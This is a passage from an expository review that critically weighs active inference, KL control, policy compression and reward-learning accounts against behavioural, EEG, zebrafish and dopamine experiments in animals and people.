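Active inference clearly did better than the hybrid model on Magic Carpet and Spaceship, which together had 45 of the 278 people. On the other two data sets, the better model depends on whether AIC or BIC is used. Gijsen and colleagues attribute this disagreement to extra parameters in the active inference models. But BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily than AIC does, so switching from AIC to BIC should then have favoured the hybrid, and it favoured active inference instead.

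People in the Magic Carpet and Spaceship experiments received a story that gave an intuitive reason for every feature of the task, and they planned more. The more someone's choices showed planning, the better active inference did relative to the hybrid (correlations of 0.71 and 0.63). In simulations with the fitted parameters, active inference reproduced the strong planning pattern and the hybrid underestimated it. In the Online and Shock experiments, people also tended to repeat rewarded choices regardless of how they had reached the room. The hybrid reproduced this, but the active inference model could not, because it had no model-free part.

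### What directed exploration added

The Magic Carpet and Spaceship players also seem to have explored on purpose. After an option led to its usual room, they tended to switch to the other option two or three trials later, whether or not they had won. Some described visiting one room several times and then deliberately aiming for the other.

Active inference only partly explained this, although it should be good at doing so. About half of the people had a λ low enough for information to affect their choices, while most of the rest were near the upper limit of 10, where the model just pursues wins. Simulated players with a low λ switched more than those with a high λ, but much less than the real players. The link between a low λ and a better fit for active inference was also weaker than the link with planning. Exploring didn't increase earnings either, as people with a high λ in the Magic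 Carpet data earned about 12% more than those with a low λ.

Gijsen and colleagues conclude that learning with probability distributions probably contributed to the better fits. Forgetting may have contributed too, since the standard hybrid has none. The version of active inference that never forgot about untried options fit every data set badly, and earlier studies had found that forgetting improves the fit of other models on this task. The two models also plan differently, since the hybrid values a room by its better option and the active inference model adds up the scores of both. To isolate the value of information, researchers would need to compare the active inference model with an otherwise identical model without the information term.

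The researchers checked whether their fits could recover λ from simulated choices. The fits usually recovered low values accurately (true and recovered values correlated at 0.85 for Magic Carpet and 0.74 for Spaceship), though some people's values were far off. The researchers report no such test for choosing between the active inference and hybrid models.

### Bandit tasks and patients

As in ordinary bandit tasks, people in the two-step task end up knowing most about the options they like. Horvath and colleagues avoided this problem in a bandit task by hiding the reward on some trials. According to Gijsen and colleagues, people's choices in that task were sensitive to an information bonus calculated as an expected KL divergence, much as in active inference. This is better evidence for an information bonus than the two-step results, because the task was designed to separate information from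 reward.

Reinforcement learning models can also include an information bonus, however. Some give a fixed bonus to the option a person has tried least, while others reduce an option's bonus each time the person tries it. When Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted rival models that all included some incentive to explore, the novelty-seeking model came first and the information-gain model second. The hybrid model in the two-step comparison had no information bonus, so it is a weak rival for testing active inference's claimed advantage in seeking information.

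In studies cited by Gijsen and colleagues, active inference models also captured unusual patterns of choice in people with substance use disorders and other psychiatric conditions. In some of this work, a person's fitted parameters stayed similar over time, and they may help to predict later symptoms. Those properties are useful in a clinical measure, but a measure can have them even if the theory behind it is wrong. A reinforcement learning model with its own exploration bonus might yield equally useful parameters. In 2022, Gijsen and colleagues still considered it unclear whether active inference's account of exploration describes people better than existing models do across a variety of tasks. The snack lotteries tested a different part of the theory by comparing models with and without an entropy term.

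### The cost of departing from a default

KL control uses divergence for another purpose, as the cost of departing from a default policy. Let π(a) be the probability that it takes action a, d(a) the probability under the default, and r(a) the expected reward. The agent maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − c KL(π ‖ d)

where c sets how much departing from the default costs. The best policy is a softmax weighted by the default:

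π*(a) ∝ d(a) exp( r(a) / c )

This has the same form as Kappen and colleagues' target, with rewards in place of costs, so the agent literally minimises a divergence.

Suppose action A earns 1, action B earns nothing, and c is 1. If the agent's default is to take each action half the time, the problem is the same as Todorov's coin, and the agent takes A 73% of the time. The table shows what changes if the default is to take A only 10% of the time.

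| Probability of A | Expected reward | Cost | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.23 | 0.232 | 0.073 | 0.159 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 2.303 | −1.303 |

The agent now does best by taking A 23% of the time, even though A is still the better action. Raising A's reward to 3 brings the rate up to 69%.

In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw use this trade-off to explain why some responses take effort. In the Stroop task, people have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, but they often read the word instead. If a lifetime of reading has made word reading the default, naming the ink carries a penalty, and people will make errors. They should make fewer errors when correct answers earn money, as an earlier experiment had found.

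A more distinctive result comes from hungry rats that learn to associate a signal with a certain food and, separately, to press a lever for the same food. When the signal appears, the rats press that lever more, even though the signal does not change what the lever delivers. They still do this after eating as much of the food as they want. In Piray and Daw's account, the signal shifts the default towards getting that food. When all rewards are zero, the softmax formula reduces to the default, so the bias should persist when the rats are full. Theories in which actions depend only on the value of their results do not predict this.

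Piray and Daw reproduced the general pattern of these effects in simulations, but did not fit their model and its rivals to individual choices. They point out that the biases come from the KL penalty alone, so a model-free learner with the same penalty would show them too. Their model also reproduces the planning pattern in the two-step task, but so does any model-based learner.

Their theory of planning does make one risky prediction, about a choice between two rooms. In the first room, every door leads by chance to a gain of 10 or a loss of 10. The second room is worth slightly more on average. An agent following the model would choose the first room, because it plans as if it could control which result it gets. Piray and Daw expect people either to make the same mistake or to avoid it by thinking for longer. In 2021 they knew of no experiment that had tested this.

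The explanation also depends on where the default policy comes from. Piray and Daw mostly assume a uniform default, but let it adapt to past behaviour when they model habits. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, a navigation study, instead uses the policy that participants learned in training, so the default is fixed before they make the choices that the theory has to explain.

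### Policy compression

An agent could also use its own overall habits as the default. *Policy compression* starts from the idea that memory is limited, so people cannot tailor every action to every situation. Let P(a) be how often someone takes action a across all situations, and π(a | s) how often they take it in situation s. The *complexity* of their policy is the average KL divergence of π(a | s) from P(a). It is zero for someone who behaves the same way everywhere. The best policy with limited complexity is

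π(a | s) ∝ P(a) exp( β Q(s, a) )

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward and β is higher for people with more capacity.

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested this on 200 people online. Participants learned which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one condition, one picture appeared 60% of the time and the others 20% each, so someone who had learned the task well would press the common picture's key about 60% of the time. For each rarer picture, that key and one other were wrong and had the same Q, so the formula predicts that people will press the common picture's key about three times as often as the other wrong key. A standard softmax learner would make both mistakes equally often.

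People did press the frequent key by mistake more often than the other keys, although the bias was small. The bias was larger in another task, where one key was correct for all three pictures and two of the pictures also had a second key that was just as good. People preferred the key that worked for all three. When the researchers halved the time limit to one second, people's policies became less complex and they pressed the frequent key by mistake more often.

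Neither of the rival models, a standard reinforcement learner and one with a working memory, predicted these biases. But the standard learner had no tendency to repeat recent key presses, a common feature of such models that the hybrid in the two-step comparison included. This tendency would also make people press a frequent key too often, so a stronger test would include it. Several versions of policy compression also had very similar BIC scores, so Lai and Gershman chose between them by how well simulations reproduced the course of learning.

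Policy compression closely resembles KL control, but *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* explains that KL control fixes the default in advance, while in policy compression the default depends on the policy itself. This dependence is why compression predicts that people will stick with whatever they have done most often. It also means that part of the target comes from the behaviour the theory is meant to explain. Lai and Gershman limit this problem by controlling the rewards and the frequency of each picture, so they can calculate which habits a capable learner would form.

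The penalty on complexity may not have the simple form these formulas assume. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) compared several possible penalties and found that one proportional to the *square* of complexity fitted people's choices best. The optimal policy still has the softmax form, because near any given level of complexity a squared penalty acts like a linear one with a particular weight. But that weight rises as policies get more complex, so a value of c estimated in an easy task should not carry over to a hard one.

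People's policies are not optimal even given their limits. Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, found that people with schizophrenia used less complex policies than healthy people. Both groups earned less than the best possible reward for the complexity they used, and the patients fell further short. Still, both groups seemed to lie on the same curve relating reward to complexity, so they may differ mainly in how much complexity they use.

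### The matching law

Animals that choose between two sources of food often follow the *matching law*, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed in 1961. Under this law, the share of choices an animal gives to an option equals the share of its rewards that comes from that option. A pigeon that gets 40 pieces of grain from the left key and 20 from the right should peck the left key two-thirds of the time. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* lists studies in which the law has explained the overall behaviour of pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and people.

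*When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* points out that the matching law differs from probability matching. Suppose two buttons give a reward on 70% and 30% of presses. Someone who always presses the better button also gets all their rewards from it, so they obey the matching law. Someone who presses it 70% of the time gets about 84% of their rewards from it (0.49 out of 0.58), not 70%, so they break the law.

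The law looks like divergence minimisation, with the shares of reward as the target. But these shares depend on the animal's own choices, and exclusive choice satisfies the law as well as any mixture does. The law also fails in a regular way. Most animals *undermatch*, meaning that they choose the richer option less often than the law requires. Researchers therefore often use a generalised version:

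ratio of choices = (ratio of rewards)^s

An exponent s of 1 gives exact matching, and an s below 1 gives undermatching. If one option supplies four times as many rewards as the other and s is 0.8, the animal chooses it 75% of the time instead of 80%. Overmatching, where s is above 1, is rare. An animal that tried only to match its choices to its rewards would have no reason to undermatch more often than it overmatched.

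Bari and Gershman offer a reason for undermatching in *Undermatching Is a Consequence of Policy Compression* (2023). Suppose the left option supplies three-quarters of the rewards in some periods, the right option supplies three-quarters in others, and matching earns the most. A matching animal would choose left 75% of the time in one kind of period and 25% in the other, a policy with a complexity of 0.131 nats. An animal with less capacity would stay closer to its overall habit of choosing each side half the time. If it chose the richer side 65% of the time, its policy would have a complexity of only 0.046 nats. Overmatching at 85% would raise the complexity to 0.270 nats and earn no more than matching, so an animal that trades reward against complexity should never overmatch.

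This prediction rules out overmatching, which is indeed rare. Bari and Gershman also predicted which task conditions would increase undermatching, and confirmed this in mice. In patients with Parkinson's disease, higher dopamine levels went with less undermatching, which they interpret as a sign of more complex policies.

Reward alone does not seem to explain why overmatching is rarer than undermatching. In simulations across many choice situations, *Matching provides efficient decisions* found that strict matching (an exponent of 1.0) and mild overmatching (1.2) did almost equally well, with gains of 90.2% and 90.5%. An animal would therefore lose little or no reward by overmatching mildly, so the rarity of this behaviour needs another explanation, such as a penalty for complexity.

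Undermatching has other possible explanations besides compression. *Bayesian deterministic decision making* shows that an agent that believes its surroundings may change will discount old evidence and undermatch, even though it always takes the option it currently thinks best. Other researchers have attributed undermatching to limits in the learning rule or to gradual drift in the strength of connections between neurons. An experimenter could separate compression from a belief in change by holding the rate of change fixed and varying how many situations the animal has to tell apart.

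### Actions or outcomes

Piray and Daw argue for the KL penalty on the grounds that it makes planning easier, and Lai and Gershman on the grounds that memory is limited. Neither reason requires the agent to prefer varied outcomes. In these models, the results of an action matter only through their expected reward, and the divergence compares the agent's policy with its default policy.

Suppose two levers both deliver a grape, and a monkey's default is to press each half the time. With a KL penalty for departing from that default, it should keep pressing both. A monkey with a target distribution over fruit has no reason to press both, since it gets a grape either way. Now suppose one lever delivers a grape or a banana with equal probability. A monkey whose target is half grapes and half bananas can match it exactly by pressing only that lever, but a KL penalty on actions would still lead it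 to press the other lever sometimes.

Many experiments cannot show this difference because each action has its own outcome. The basic form of Piray and Daw's model also assumes that every action leads reliably to one next state. In a maze that works this way, a default over actions is also a default over places, so an animal that sticks to its usual turns looks like one that prefers its usual places.

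The sated rats come closest to having a target over outcomes, since the signal makes a particular food more probable under their default. But that default reflects what the rats have learned to expect, and it still leads them to press the lever for food they have just eaten their fill of.

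## Brain recordings: which quantities neural activity tracks

Suppose a monkey sees one of five pictures, which are followed by juice 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. When juice arrives, a neuron fires more strongly the less likely the juice was. The neuron could be tracking *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If juice is worth 1 and its probability is p, this error is 1 − p. The neuron could also be tracking surprise, which is −ln p. Across the five pictures, the two quantities have a correlation of 0.996, so it would be very hard to tell from a recording of these trials which one the neuron tracks.

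Trials without juice can distinguish reward prediction error from surprise. If a picture signals juice with probability p and no juice comes, the reward prediction error is −p and the surprise is −ln(1 − p). The prediction error is therefore lowest, and the surprise highest, after the 90% picture. A neuron that tracks reward prediction error, as many dopamine neurons seem to, should then fire less than usual, while one that tracks surprise should fire more.

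A similar problem arises when one theory's quantity contains another's, as expected free energy contains expected reward. Suppose that, from trial to trial, the reward part varies with a standard deviation of 2 and the information part varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The sum then has a correlation of 0.97 with reward. If a brain region tracks only reward, with a correlation of 0.30, it will also correlate with the sum at about 0.29. To show that the region tracks the sum, researchers need evidence that information explains some of the activity that reward does not.

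### Paying a ranger for information

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, tested active inference on choices and brain activity together. Twenty-five people played 120 rounds of an apple-collecting game that determined their pay, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG).

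In each round, players chose between two paths. The left path always gave 6 apples. The right path gave between 0 and 12, averaging 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one. The context changed at random from round to round. In some rounds, players could first give a ranger one apple to find out the context.

Players usually paid the ranger an apple to learn the context. This could reflect curiosity, but it was also the best way to collect apples. A player who doesn't ask averages six apples on either path. One who asks can take the right-hand path in the good context and the left-hand path in the bad one, averaging 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after paying the ranger. A reward maximiser who knew the odds would therefore ask every time.

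Zhang and colleagues fitted three models to each person's choices: an active inference model, a model-free reinforcement learner and a model-based one. The active inference model had the best BIC score, even though it had five free parameters and the other two had two and three. But neither of the other models had a parameter for an information bonus, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one on the two-step task. The active inference model also did not capture that players still occasionally took the right path in the bad context late in the game, perhaps because they had forgotten its odds and wanted to check.

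The winning model differs considerably from divergence minimisation. Its score adds up information about the right path's payoffs, information about the current context, and the expected log probability of the outcome under the player's preferences, but it has no term for the entropy of outcomes. The researchers also fitted a separate weight for each of the three parts to the player, whereas standard expected free energy weights them equally.

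### What the EEG showed

Zhang and colleagues use "novelty" for uncertainty about payoffs, which players can reduce by sampling a path, and "variability" for uncertainty about the context. To study novelty, they compared brain activity in the two halves of the game, since players knew the payoffs better in the second half. Activity differed over the frontal, central and left parietal parts of the scalp. However, players were also more practised and probably more tired by then.

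To study uncertainty about the context, the researchers compared rounds where players had asked the ranger with rounds where they had not. Activity over the frontal and central areas differed, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One passage explains why the response might be greater when players know the context, while another reports a greater response when they do not.

The researchers then estimated where in the brain the signals came from and looked for regions whose activity rose or fell with each quantity in the model.

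| Stage of the round | Quantity | Region they highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to ask | Expected free energy | Frontal pole |
| Deciding whether to ask | Value of learning the context | Medial orbitofrontal cortex |
| Deciding whether to ask | Expected reward | Middle temporal gyrus |
| Hearing the answer | Information gained about the context | Medial orbitofrontal cortex |
| Choosing a path | Expected free energy | Rostral middle frontal gyrus |
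| Choosing a path | Value of learning the payoffs | Rostral middle frontal gyrus |
| Choosing a path | Expected reward | Rostral middle frontal gyrus |
| Seeing the apples | Information gained about payoffs | Precentral gyrus |

When players chose a path, expected free energy, the value of information and expected reward all correlated with activity in the same brain region. Each regression included only one of these quantities, so the results cannot show whether expected free energy explains any activity that reward does not. Expected free energy and expected reward also become harder to tell apart as players learn the payoffs. Zhang and colleagues say that expected free energy correlated more strongly with brain activity than reward did, and may therefore be closer to the value that guides choice. A regression that included both reward and the value of information would test this better.

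When players were deciding whether to ask, the two quantities correlated with activity in different regions, and the correlation with reward began earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the brain works out the reward first and then adds the value of information. However, it is uncertain how reliable the locations are.

eLife published its reviewers' comments with *The Neural Correlates of Novelty and Variability in Human Decision-Making*. One reviewer called the study compelling, but another objected that an earlier version did not correct for the large number of statistical tests. The researchers had replied that their correlations lasted too long to be chance, but the reviewer rejected this argument. With 250 samples a second over two seconds, each region is tested 500 times, and about 25 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Neighbouring samples are also similar, so chance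 results tend to occur in consecutive samples.

Zhang and colleagues then applied a correction, and some of the significant regions changed. They conceded that their regression results were "somewhat unstable", possibly because they had used an average head shape instead of scanning each person. A third reviewer noted that the regions found also depended on the method used to locate the signals. The reviewer also noted that the researchers had filtered out activity slower than one cycle per second, which could include signals that build up gradually during a decision or over the game.

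### Fish that expect the scenery to move

Recording individual cells avoids having to locate signals from outside the skull. Torigoe, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Zebrafish capable of generating future state prediction error show improved active avoidance*, held adult zebrafish in place among four screens and imaged part of the forebrain. The fish were genetically modified so that active neurons glowed. When a fish beat its tail, the scenery on the screens moved backwards, as if the fish were swimming forwards.

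If the surroundings turned blue, the fish had ten seconds to swim to a red area, or it received an electric shock. If they turned red, the fish had to stay where it was. Of 129 fish, 45 learned to respond correctly in at least 80% of trials. The researchers analysed 32 that reached this standard again in the next session.

An algorithm sorted the neurons into groups that tended to be active together. In 24 of the 32 fish, one group started responding to blue as training went on, which suggests the fish had learned that blue meant danger. Torigoe and colleagues then changed the setup so that tail beats no longer moved the scenery. The fish still beat their tails when they saw blue, and in ten fish another group of neurons stayed active for as long as they did this without the scenery moving.

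In nine of these ten fish, the same group of neurons was also active in normal trials when the fish failed to swim, but not when it escaped. The fish beat their tails hard when the scenery was disconnected and not at all in the failed trials, so the neurons' activity didn't just reflect commands to the tail. Both times, the fish saw blue scenery that did not move. Torigoe and colleagues suggest that the neurons signal the difference between what the fish sees and the moving scenery it would see if it were escaping.

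This resembles active inference's idea of a preference written as an expectation. A fish that isn't swimming has no reason to forecast that the scenery will move, so the "expectation" seems to describe what ought to happen. A simpler possibility is that these neurons have learned to signal that a shock is close, because in normal trials blue scenery that stays still leads to a shock.

Torigoe and colleagues also compared eight fish that had both groups of neurons with 16 that had only the danger group. On successful trials, the eight spent less time halted on the way to the red area, although they halted about as often. The difference was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.028) but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-tailed test. A further test that included four fish from a follow-up experiment gave p = 0.011. Fish with and without the error signal needed a similar number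 of trials to learn, so the signal does not seem necessary for learning to escape.

Torigoe and colleagues explain the steadier swimming with a simulation. In it, reaching safety strengthens the connection between seeing blue and swimming. In simulated fish that also have the error signal, every halt strengthens the connection too, because the scenery stops moving. These fish halted less, as the real ones did. However, the researchers did not switch the neurons on or off, an experiment they say is still needed, so the real fish may have swum more steadily for some other reason. Even if the researchers are right about the neurons, a single expected scene works like a set point, and the task gave the fish no chance to show a preference for variety.

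### Reading beliefs from a network

The 2025 preprint *Predicting individual learning trajectories in zebrafish via the free-energy principle* tries to infer each fish's beliefs from its neural activity. The researchers fitted an artificial network to images of zebrafish brains during a similar task in virtual reality, then translated the network into an active inference agent with its own prior beliefs. The agents reproduced differences between individual fish. They predicted later changes in the fish's neural activity and connections, and how accurately each fish would perform after training.

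A single artificial neuron shows how such a translation can work. Suppose its firing rate is

1 / (1 + exp(−u))

where u is −1.10 when the neuron has no input and 1.10 when a certain input is active. The neuron then fires at 0.25 of its maximum rate without the input and 0.75 with it. These numbers also describe an observer who thinks there is a 25% chance of danger, then sees a sign that is nine times as likely in danger as in safety, and raises the estimate to 75%. We can call the neuron's baseline a prior and its connection a piece of evidence, but the neuron works the same way whatever we call them.

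*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* applied this kind of translation to cultured rat neurons. It explains that any network can be described as performing Bayesian inference if its activity and the changes in its connections minimise the same cost function. Being able to translate a fish's network into beliefs is therefore not evidence that the fish has them.

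The predictions are better evidence because they could have been wrong. They support the fitted network as a model of how the fish learns. But the network would make the same predictions if nobody described it in terms of beliefs or free energy. To test the principle itself, researchers would need to compare this model with networks whose activity and learning do not minimise a shared cost function.

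### A goal made from two models of the world

Larval zebrafish swim against a current to hold their position. If an experimenter fixes a larva in place so that swimming has no effect on what it sees, it eventually gives up, then later tries again. Mu and colleagues found in 2019 that certain neurons signal each failed attempt. Support cells called astrocytes add up these signals and eventually activate other neurons that suppress swimming.

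Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, looked for a goal that would make a simulated fish behave in this way. Their simulated fish has two models that predict what it will sense after each movement. It learns the first in normal water, and this model then stays fixed. The second keeps learning from the fish's current surroundings. The mismatch between them is a KL divergence:

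ε = KL( prediction of the fixed model ‖ prediction of the current model )

Both predictions are bell curves of the same width, so ε is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. When the simulated fish tries to swim but can't move, the fixed model predicts that the scenery will shift, while the current model has learned to predict no shift, so the mismatch is large. When the fish rests, the two models should mostly agree.

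However, the fish does not minimise this divergence. Its reward is the size of the difference between the mismatch and a running average of past mismatches:

reward = | average ε − ε |

If the average is 2, a mismatch of 5 earns a reward of 3, a mismatch of 0 earns 2, and a mismatch of 2 earns nothing. The fish therefore earns the most reward by alternating between swimming and resting. If it minimised the mismatch, it would probably rest permanently. The divergence also compares two models of how the world works, and neither model includes the fish's preferences about outcomes.

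With this goal, the simulated fish kept switching between swimming and resting, as real larvae do. Simulated fish with four other exploration goals, including seeking prediction errors and seeking learning progress, ended up always active or always passive. Keller and colleagues then matched each recorded neuron and astrocyte to the artificial unit whose activity was most similar around the moment the fish gave up. The model with the new goal accounted for nearly all the variation that a model could be expected to explain. It did better than models with the other exploration goals or with goals of saving energy or acting unpredictably.

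The match is less impressive than it sounds because different larvae had almost identical patterns of brain activity around these moments, so a model that captured the common pattern would score well for every fish. Keller and colleagues also designed the goal with the known circuit in mind. The mismatch corresponds to the neurons that signal failed attempts, and the running average to the astrocytes.

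A different goal came first in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which used recordings of nine fruit flies walking on a ball in the dark. Activity in one small brain region predicted whether a fly would turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for the fly's movements over the same period. The researchers trained simulated flies on 20 goals without any outside reward. With nine of these goals, the simulated flies either never turned or turned only one way.

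The goal that best matched both behaviour and brain activity was one called DIAYN, short for "diversity is all you need". It rewards

I(s; z) + H(a | s, z)

where s is what the fly senses, a is its action and z is a "skill", or style of exploring, that it keeps for the whole session. The first term rewards skills that lead to recognisably different experiences. The second rewards varied actions within each skill. The simulated fly's internal activity predicted its turns with an accuracy of 82.1%, and its movements did so with 74.7%. Both figures are higher than in real flies, but the ratio between them is the same, at 1.10. Different skills also turned left or right by preference, about as much as individual flies did.

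This result fits Hafner and colleagues' framework better than the zebrafish studies do. In that framework, z can stand for a skill, and a close link between skills and inputs lowers the joint divergence. But DIAYN sets no target for what the fly senses, so it gives the fly no preferred distribution to match. Kutscher and colleagues also tested goals that reward varied sensory input directly. These goals are closer to the entropy term in divergence minimisation, but they fitted the flies less well. One matched the flies' average turning bias but not the differences between individuals.

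### Surprise or adaptation in the cortex

Predictive coding, which Mangalam criticises, gets much of its support from "oddball" experiments. An animal sees the same image several times and then a different one, and its neurons respond strongly to the change. That response could be a prediction error. But neurons also adapt, responding less to a repeated stimulus, so the new image may get a strong response just because the neurons that detect it have not adapted.

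Researchers can separate these explanations by making the change predictable. For example, an experimenter shows an animal two images, A and B, in the sequence A A A B until the animal has learned it, and then occasionally shows A A A A instead.

| Last image | Expected? | Response if neurons signal errors | Response if neurons adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, after three As | Yes | Weak | Strong |
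| A, after three As | No | Strong | Weak |

In *Adaptation, not prediction, drives neuronal spiking responses in mammalian sensory cortex*, Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used this design while recording individual neurons throughout the visual systems of mice and monkeys. Their later account, *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking*, reports that responses to the predictable change dominated in more than half of all neurons, even in higher areas, which should have anticipated the change. The unexpected repetition produced a response only in higher areas.

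In the same account, the researchers also used light to control inhibitory neurons and found no sign, in either species, of the subtraction of predictions from input that predictive coding proposes. The error signals they did find seemed to travel from higher areas of the cortex to lower ones, whereas in the theory they travel from lower to higher. These results are strong evidence against the standard version of predictive coding in early visual areas. They also suggest that higher areas do keep track of what to expect, and the later title is accordingly less dismissive of prediction.

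The animals in this experiment only watched, and prediction may matter more when an animal is moving. Some neurons in the visual cortex of mice respond when a running mouse's view suddenly stops moving, which looks like an error between expected and actual motion. But Muzzu and Saleem (2021, cited in *A framework for disentangling spatial and visual neural representations*, 2025) found strong responses when moving stripes stopped, even though the stripes' motion did not depend on the mouse's running. Many of these neurons may therefore just detect a visual change. This explanation works less well for Torigoe and colleagues' zebrafish, whose error signal appeared only with training.

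Neural responses to missing sounds are harder to explain by adaptation, because there is no new stimulus to excite neurons that haven't adapted. *Detecting absence* (2025) reports a dedicated prediction-error signal for such omissions in the auditory thalamus, which relays sound to the cortex. Some neurons therefore probably do signal errors, even if many supposed examples are adaptation. However, *Deviance Detection and Regularity Sensitivity in Dissociated Neuronal Cultures* (2025) reports that responses to unexpected stimuli also occur in cultured neurons, so these responses are not in themselves a sign of purposeful behaviour.

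### Expecting something and preferring it

Even if neuroscientists proved that the whole brain works using prediction errors, this would not show that animals act to minimise divergence from a preferred distribution, because an animal can accurately predict outcomes it does not prefer. For example, a zebrafish might get a shock in 95% of blue trials whatever it does, and learn to expect shocks at that rate. The divergence between what happens and what it expects is then zero. If its preferred distribution gives a shock a probability of only 1%, the divergence between what happens and what it prefers is 4.18 nats.

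A reward maximiser that plans ahead, like the model-based learner in the two-step task, needs good predictions too, and it uses prediction errors to correct its model. In active inference, an animal can also remove an error by acting until the world fits the prediction. A recording of the error alone cannot show whether the animal will correct its model or act on the world, particularly if the animal is only watching a screen.

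Even a neuron that compared events with preferences might not be tracking a divergence. The animal described earlier prefers two patches equally but spends nine days in ten in the left one. A neuron that tracked −ln τ would respond equally to both patches. The divergence depends on ln(p/τ), so a neuron that tracked this would respond differently to the two patches because the animal had spent more time in one of them.

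None of these studies tested for a signal of this kind, and adaptation would make it hard to identify. A neuron that responded more strongly in the right patch might be signalling that the visit brought the animal closer to its target, or it might have adapted to the left patch, where the animal spends most of its time.

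## Interventions on dopamine and on cultured neurons

A recording can show that neurons' firing varies with some quantity, but not that the animal's behaviour depends on that firing. To test that, researchers have to change the neurons' activity and see what follows. They have often done this with dopamine neurons, a small population in the midbrain that releases dopamine across much of the forebrain. Others have grown neurons in dishes, where they can control the electrical input and see how the cells adapt.

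### Reward errors or confidence

Reinforcement learning theorists think that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, which teach an animal what its situation is worth. The usual formula is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the reward the animal expected from its current situation onwards, V(next) is the reward it expects from the next situation onwards, and γ discounts later rewards. The animal then adds a fraction of δ to V(now).

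Suppose a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, and a monkey adjusts its prediction by 20% of each error. The first drop produces an error of 1 and raises the light's value to 0.2. The second produces an error of 0.8 and raises it to 0.36. Eventually the juice produces no error, but the light, which comes without warning, produces an error of about 1. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −1. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this. They fire at unexpected juice, then at the signal that predicts it, and pause when expected juice does not come.

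Active inference researchers have proposed instead that dopamine signals precision, the agent's confidence in its beliefs about which action to take. The agent gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−precision × G), where G is the plan's expected free energy. If two plans have G values of 1 and 2, the agent picks the one with the lower value 73% of the time when precision is 1 and 95% when it is 3. The agent also estimates what its precision should be, and raises that estimate when its plans look likely to lead to outcomes it prefers. A light that predicts juice therefore raises precision, while juice the agent already expected changes it little. In *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference*, FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2015) simulated this process and obtained signals that closely resembled recorded dopamine activity.

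Recordings from simple conditioning therefore cannot show whether dopamine signals reward prediction error or precision. But a reward prediction error changes what the animal will do next time, whereas precision changes how consistently it takes its best option now.

In *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* (2015), Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, who also ran the snack experiment, scanned people who were deciding how long to wait for a high offer before accepting a low one, at the risk of losing everything. An active inference model fitted the choices better than utility maximisation did, and its trial-by-trial estimates of precision predicted activity in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons. But the scanner measured blood oxygen, not dopamine. News that improves a player's prospects raises both precision and the reward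 prediction error, so activity that follows one will tend to follow the other.

A divergence account does not need the precision reading. An agent could learn from ordinary prediction errors to minimise a divergence if its reward r for each outcome were ln τ(x) − ln p(x), the log of the target probability minus the log of the actual one. For the animal that prefers two patches equally but spends nine days in ten in the left one, a visit to the left would be worth −0.59 and a visit to the right 1.61. A dopamine teaching signal is compatible with both this account and reward maximisation. The two accounts differ in whether r depends on how often the outcome already occurs.

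### Switching dopamine neurons on and off

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, used an effect called *blocking*. Rats first learned that a sound predicted sugar water. The experimenters then added a visual signal to the sound and gave the same sugar water afterwards. Rats normally learn little about the added signal, because the sound already predicts the sugar water and there is no prediction error to learn from.

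The researchers had genetically modified the rats so that light delivered through an optical fibre activated their dopamine neurons. When they activated these neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the visual signal and later responded to it on its own. Activating the neurons between trials did not have this effect. In 2016, Chang, Esber and colleagues found that briefly silencing dopamine neurons when an expected reward arrived made rats respond less to its signal later, as if the reward had been disappointing.

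These experiments show that brief changes in dopamine can cause learning. The precision reading can explain this, but less directly. In FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston's simulations, stimulating dopamine neurons made the agent wrongly infer that it had reached a good outcome and learn from that mistake. Their simulations also reproduced evidence that animals deprived of dopamine can still learn but perform worse. The explanation is coherent, but it requires a false inference that the stimulation experiments did not measure.

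Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) tested whether the burst of dopamine at a reward-predicting signal is an error or the prediction itself. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will also learn to respond to a tone that comes before the light, even without food. If the burst at the light is an error that drives this learning, silencing it should prevent the rat from learning about the tone. If the burst carries the prediction of food, silencing it should also make the food surprising again and so undo blocking, the failure to learn about a new signal when the food is already predicted. Silencing the dopamine neurons prevented learning about the tone but left blocking intact, which favours the error account. A defender of the precision reading could reply that precision concerns plans and not food, but would need to explain why the rats stopped learning about the tone.

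Drugs provide a more direct test of precision, because a drug that lowers it should make choices less consistent without slowing learning. Cinotti, Fresno and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation trade-off in rats*. Rats given a dopamine blocker chose more randomly among three levers, but their estimated learning rate did not change. In people, however, Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues (2020) found that L-dopa, which raises dopamine levels, reduced directed exploration of uncertain options and left random exploration largely unchanged.

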